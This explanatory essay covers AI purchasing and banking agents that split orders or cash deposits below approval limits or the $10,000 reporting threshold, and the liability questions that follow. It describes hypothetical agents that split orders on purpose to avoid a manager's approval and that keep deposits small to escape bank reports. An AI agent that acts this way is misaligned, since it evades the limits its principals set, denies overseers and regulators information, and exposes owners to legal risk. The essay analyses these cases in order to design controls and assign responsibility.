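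A principal can remove that uncertainty by telling the agent, for example, to work out the full cost of each request before placing the first order, include anything its subagents buy, and ask for approval if the total is above $500. Agent A can follow this easily because it knows from the start that it needs ten monitors. A forgetful agent can follow it if it has a ledger to check. Subagents need a shared ledger or a root agent that adds up their purchases.

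Agent B might ignore the instruction, but it would then be breaking an explicit rule instead of exploiting a gap in one. An auditor could establish the breach from the order records and the text of the request, without asking why the agent split the order. The instruction is more likely to work as a plain command in the prompt than as an entry in a handbook. Most models in Okamoto and colleagues' experiment always followed a plain command in the prompt, and the agents that broke the $40 cap had rarely searched the handbook.

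Comparing the two instructions could also help a developer find out why an agent splits orders. Suppose it splits the monitor order in 90 of 100 runs with no extra instruction, in 60 when told not to evade the limit, and in three when told to count the total. Many of those 60 splits were probably unintended, since the agent rarely split the order when told to count. The comparison is only suggestive, because telling an agent not to evade the limit might also prompt one that never meant to evade it to consider the total for the first time.

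Developers' instructions don't guarantee behaviour. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin reports. Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's models have improved. Researchers divided its constitution into 205 rules and found that newer models trained on it were much less likely to break them than older models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI ‘constitution’ shows early promise in regulating models’ behavior, researchers say* (2026). A model could improve overall, though, without getting better at counting its spending. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* finds significant gaps in the public evidence on whether models follow such documents. Outsiders can test the models themselves or read what developers publish about their tests and procedures.

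Even an instruction that agents almost always follow leaves a risk that enforcement would remove. If agents make 1,000 purchases above the limit in a year and follow the instruction 99% of the time, nobody reviews the other ten. Those ten may not be typical, because an agent that disobeys on purpose has most reason to do so when it expects a refusal. Software that checks the total would stop all ten if every payment goes through it and it groups the orders correctly.

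The agent can help group orders, since it can usually identify which ones serve the same request and the payment software can't. A principal could give each request a number, instruct the agent to attach that number to every order for the request, and have the software apply the approval limit to each request's total. The software would also enforce a larger monthly limit on the agent's total spending. An honest agent would then rarely have to ask about unrelated purchases, and an agent that put false numbers on its orders could spend no more than the monthly limit without approval.

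## Who is responsible when nobody meant to evade

The principal bears most of the loss when an agent gets around an approval limit the principal set. If the limit is set by law, the loss falls on other people, and prosecutors and courts have to decide whether anyone is responsible. Structuring is a hard case because the crime requires a purpose to evade, and an agent can split cash deposits without any person having that purpose.

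### A bakery banks its cash

Suppose a bakery takes in $27,000 in cash a week and its owner tells an agent to bank the money as efficiently as possible. The agent books a courier, who charges $40 to carry up to $9,000 and $150 for a larger load. It therefore schedules deposits of $9,000 on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, which costs $120 a week instead of $150. Each deposit is below $10,000, so the bank files no automatic report. The owner has never thought about the reports.

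Nobody has committed structuring. Prosecutors could prove the pattern of deposits, and perhaps that the owner had heard of the reports, but not a purpose to evade them. So far, the agent hasn't created a new gap in the law, because an owner who worked out the same schedule by hand to save $30 on the courier would also be innocent. The government gets no report in either case, and Congress accepted that result when it required a purpose to evade.

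The bank's duties don't depend on the owner's innocence. If a holiday closes the bank on Monday and the agent moves that deposit to Wednesday, the bank receives $18,000 from the bakery in one day and must report it. It must also file a suspicious activity report if it has reason to suspect evasion. The amounts alone don't require one, but the bank may well ask about the deposits. Replying that software picks the dates wouldn't be enough, because an owner who had told the software to evade reports could say the same, so the owner would do better to show the bank the courier's price list.

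In another version of this case, the courier charges $40 for any load. One deposit a week would cost $40, but the agent still makes three, for $120. The agent writes in its log, which the owner never reads, that it keeps every deposit below $10,000 to avoid a report, because the bank once asked questions about a $27,000 deposit and delayed the money by a day.

A human bookkeeper who did this would be guilty of structuring. If the bakery were a company, prosecutors might be able to charge it too, because US law can attribute an employee's crime to the employer. But they can't charge the agent, which isn't a legal person, and the owner had no purpose to evade. So when an agent arranges the same deposits for the same reason, perhaps no one is guilty of a crime.

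Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, use the term "Hard AI Crime" for cases in which a machine does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but no identifiable person is criminally to blame. Their main example is a program that buys class materials for Harvard students. Its programmers take reasonable care, but it learns from online discussions to order radioactive material, and students die. They also describe a real program, Random Darknet Shopper, which artists gave $100 in bitcoin a week to spend in an online marketplace. It bought ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. Swiss police seized the program but later returned it with all its purchases except the ecstasy.

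Many crimes have a reckless or negligent version, for which it matters a great deal whether the harm was foreseeable. A developer who ignores a serious risk that a program will kill someone can be guilty of a form of homicide without wanting anyone to die. Structuring has no such version. It requires a purpose to evade, so it isn't enough that the bakery's owner should have foreseen that an agent told to be efficient would avoid paperwork.

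### When a person does know

If the owner tells the agent to keep deposits under $10,000 so that the bank won't report them, the owner is guilty, whatever one thinks about the agent's state of mind. Abbott and Sarch compare such cases to innocent agency, the doctrine that makes an adult liable for sending a five-year-old to deliver drugs. A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), covers anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that is a crime. Prosecutors might still prefer to charge the owner directly with structuring, because the word "willfully" in § 2(b) could let the owner argue, as Waldemar Ratzlaf did, that they didn't know structuring was illegal.

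An owner who gives such an instruction also leaves evidence. *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) discusses the first US criminal conviction for spoofing with high-speed trading software. Spoofing means placing orders and withdrawing them once they have moved the price. The programmer testified that the trader, Michael Coscia, had asked for a program that would act "like a decoy". Bathaee expected such direct testimony to be rare, but people instruct language models in writing, so prosecutors may need only the prompt to show intent.

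The owner's position is less clear if they never gave the instruction but notice the pattern and let it continue. Bathaee suggests that a trader who suspects software of spoofing, and then doesn't monitor or limit it, may be willfully blind. Under the Supreme Court decision Bathaee cites, willful blindness requires a person to believe a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A bakery owner who suspected the agent of avoiding reports and then switched off its log would probably meet that standard.

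However, willful blindness can substitute only for knowledge, and structuring also requires purpose. An owner who knows that the deposits produce no reports is still innocent if they keep the schedule because the courier is cheap. If they keep it because it produces no reports, they have adopted the agent's purpose, and prosecutors could argue that every later deposit is structuring. A change in the courier's prices might show the owner's reason. If each trip now costs $40 and the owner tells the agent to continue making three a week instead of one, prosecutors will want to know why the owner is paying an extra $80 a week.

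The developer may also know that the product splits deposits. One who advertises an agent that "keeps you off the bank's reports" is purposely helping customers evade them. One who finds the splitting in testing and sells the agent anyway, without wanting it to split deposits, has knowledge but not purpose. Prosecutors might try to treat this developer as an accomplice, because intent or knowledge can be enough, as Abbott and Sarch note. But a developer can be an accomplice only if someone else commits a crime, and customers who don't know why the agent splits deposits aren't committing one.

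In principle, it is easier to hold the developer liable under civil law. If a bank closed a customer's account because of the deposits, the customer might sue the developer over a defective design. But the main harm is that the government loses information, and ordinary product liability is a poor remedy for that.

### Objective standards

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that the law should stop looking for an actual intention, and that people shouldn't be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent. Courts could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used it behaved reasonably. Courts already treat promises and statements in a similar way. Rane cites a Canadian tribunal that held an airline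 liable for false information from its chatbot without asking what the chatbot intended.

According to Ayres and Balkin, the best reasons for testing a person's actual state of mind are to protect liberty and to avoid deterring innocent conduct. These reasons don't apply to today's programs, which have no liberty to protect, but they do apply to the bakery's owner, who would pay the penalty. The missing report is a foreseeable result of the deposits even when the agent splits them only to save $30. Presuming intent would therefore make the owner liable for a schedule that would have been lawful if they had planned it themselves.

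A test of reasonable care is fairer to the owner. Ayres and Balkin point to a bill that Senators Kennedy and Warner introduced in December 2023, which would remove the need to prove a guilty state of mind for securities violations involving AI unless the person responsible had taken "reasonable steps" to prevent them. A similar rule for cash might fine a business whose agent evaded reports unless someone had been checking the agent's schedules. Never checking seems to merit a fine but not a prison sentence. The bakery might satisfy such a rule by having a person look at any run of deposits just below $10,000 and ask the agent to explain it.

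### Opaque systems

Bathaee argues that tests of intent fail when nobody can tell how a system reaches its decisions. In his example, a designer tells a trading program only to make a profit. The program learns to place and cancel orders and to repost news on Twitter around its trades, and the price of a stock it often trades collapses. The designer never intended to manipulate the market and can't work out whether the program's strategy depended on manipulation. If liability requires intent to manipulate, investors who sue will almost never win.

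Bathaee proposes a sliding scale that depends on how closely people supervise the system and how well they can understand it. Applied to the bakery, it would look roughly like this:

| | The owner can see why the agent chose the schedule | The owner can't see why |
|---|---|---|
| The owner checks the schedule each week | Ordinary tests of intent apply | Relying on an unexplained schedule is evidence about the owner's intent |
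| The agent runs unsupervised | The owner is liable for carelessness in choosing, testing or monitoring the agent | The owner bears the risk of what the agent does |

The scale gives owners a reason to supervise their agents and to choose ones they can understand. It fits the bakery less well than the trading program, because the bakery's main problem is that no person shares the agent's purpose, and a more transparent agent wouldn't change that. Anyone can already see the dates and amounts, and the agent's log records a reason, although such written reasons aren't always reliable.

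Bathaee opposes making strict liability the general rule. He argues that it encourages people to take precautions and buy insurance, but they can't do either sensibly if they can't predict what the system will do. It could also keep out small companies that can't afford the risk. The argument is weaker for an agent sold to handle cash in the United States, because its developer can easily predict that it will encounter the $10,000 threshold and can test what it does there.

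### Treating the agent's purpose as real

Abbott and Sarch sketch how a court could find that a program itself had a purpose. They use the philosopher Michael Bratman's idea that someone who intends an outcome watches whether they are succeeding and adjusts to make the outcome more likely. The bakery's agent would fit this description if it added a fourth deposit to keep each one below $10,000 when weekly takings rose to $33,000, or if it switched to two deposits of $13,500 when the Treasury raised the threshold to $20,000.

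Lagioia and Sartor similarly argue in *AI Systems Under Criminal Law* that some systems can meet the mental requirements of a crime. They consider three ways to prove that a system did. Investigators could inspect the system's internal workings, but these may be unreadable or no longer available. They could ask the system about its goals, but its answers could be false. Or they could presume that the system intended any result it could foresee as highly likely, which would again count the $30 saving as evasion.

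Even if a court finds that the agent had a purpose, it still has to decide whom to hold liable. Abbott and Sarch think punishing AI is coherent in theory but not worth the disruption. It would require giving AI systems some form of legal personality, which they worry could gradually lead to rights as well. They prefer to assign each system a "Responsible Person" and penalise that person for failing to supervise it properly. For a commercial product, the default would be the manufacturer or supplier. The bakery's software supplier would then have to supervise deposits that it might never see. It couldn't pass that responsibility to the bakery by contract, because Abbott and Sarch don't think suppliers of commercial products should be able to shift liability to consumers.

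*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a specific purpose. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, the paper separates whether intent can be attributed to the system from whether the system is a legal person. Under such an approach, a court might attribute the agent's purpose to the bakery, as it might a bookkeeper's. This is easier to defend when a company pays a fine than when an owner who knew nothing faces prison.

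*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) notes that recent statutes in California and New York refer to the risk that advanced models will do things that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did them, a list that doesn't include structuring. *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* (2024) reports that no major legislative initiative in the European Union had yet adapted criminal liability to AI.

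### Duties for the agent itself

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, would place legal duties directly on AI agents and require developers to design agents that obey them. These duties would supplement the liability of developers and users. They focus mainly on future agents as capable as human experts, in high-stakes settings such as government, where officials' legal immunity can make liability a weak safeguard. They point out that current models can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language, whereas earlier writers often assumed that programmers would have to translate laws into code.

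The proposal for law-following agents would help most when the owner wants to evade reports, because the agent would refuse the instruction, and less when nobody gives such an instruction. The same three deposits are legal if they are meant to save money on the courier and illegal if they are meant to avoid a report, so to obey the law the agent would have to identify its own reason for choosing them. An agent trained into a habit of making small deposits might cite the courier's price even if the price had not affected its choice. A duty to tell the owner whenever a schedule splits a large sum into deposits below the threshold would be easier to follow and to check.

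Enforcement is also a problem, since nobody can imprison a program. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that legal personhood for AI is neither necessary nor sufficient. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have been legal persons, but they have acted through human officeholders whom the authorities could question, prosecute and replace. O'Keefe and colleagues would require developers to build agents that follow the law, which partly meets this objection. In practice, though, regulators would then be enforcing a design standard against companies.

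### After a breach inside an organisation

An organisation can act on a breach of its own approval limit with weaker evidence than a prosecutor needs, because it doesn't have to prove a crime. Whatever the agent's motive, the organisation should pause related orders, add up what the agent has spent and decide whether to keep the goods. It should save the agent's instructions, log and exact model version for later tests. It should also repair the limit, because if one agent could spend $1,900 without approval, others can too.

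The remedy should depend on whether the agent meant to evade the limit. Lagioia and Sartor argue that a system that causes harm innocently needs either a narrower range of tasks or to get better at foreseeing the effects of its actions. A system that causes harm deliberately can already foresee them, so the remedy is to change its aim. The same distinction applies well to splitting, where a ledger will help an agent that lost count of its spending but will only show an evading agent how much more it can spend without approval.

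| What the organisation finds | What to change besides the limit |
|---|---|
| The split was a by-product of planning | Have the agent ask once for the whole request |
| The agent could have checked the total but didn't | Give it a ledger and require it to check |
| Training left the agent with a habit of placing small orders | Retrain or replace the model |
| The agent split the order to avoid approval | Narrow its authority, investigate, then retrain or replace it |
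| An employee told the agent to avoid approval | Correct the instructions and deal with the employee |

The repaired limit is the only change needed for Agent A, which placed five orders because there were five offices. Under it, the agent will ask for approval of the full $1,900, and once the manager agrees it can place five orders as before. Cutting its limit from $500 to $200 would only make it ask about small purchases that nobody was worried about. Retraining it to combine orders could make it worse at its job, because someone would then have to forward the monitors from one address to the other four.

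Agent B, which split the order to avoid approval, needs the repaired limit too, but that isn't enough. Until the organisation knows more, agent B could prepare orders for a person to place, and it shouldn't have access to a saved company card that bypasses the payment software. Someone should also review its earlier purchases, starting with groups of small orders that served one request.

The investigation should then look for the cause. An employee may have told agent B to avoid bothering the manager, or the agent's instructions may put so much weight on speed that a three-day wait for approval counts as failure. In either case, changing the instructions or the approval process may be enough. If the behaviour comes from the model's training, the organisation should tell the developer and check its other agents, because every agent that uses the same model with similar instructions may split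 orders in the same way.

Before restoring agent B's authority, the organisation can test the retrained version on purchases above the limit. Even if the agent asks for approval in all of 100 runs, its true rate of evasion could be as high as about 3%, because an agent with that rate would pass every run about one time in twenty. So the organisation still needs software that checks the total.

Often the organisation has only the order records and can't tell from them whether it is dealing with agent A or agent B. It can still fix the limit and have a person check the agent's orders for a month. Once it has seen the pattern, it can't claim to be surprised if the pattern recurs. Bathaee compares autonomous AI to a human agent whose employer can be liable for negligent supervision. If the agent's next split harms a customer or supplier, a court could reasonably ask why the organisation had left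 it running unchanged.
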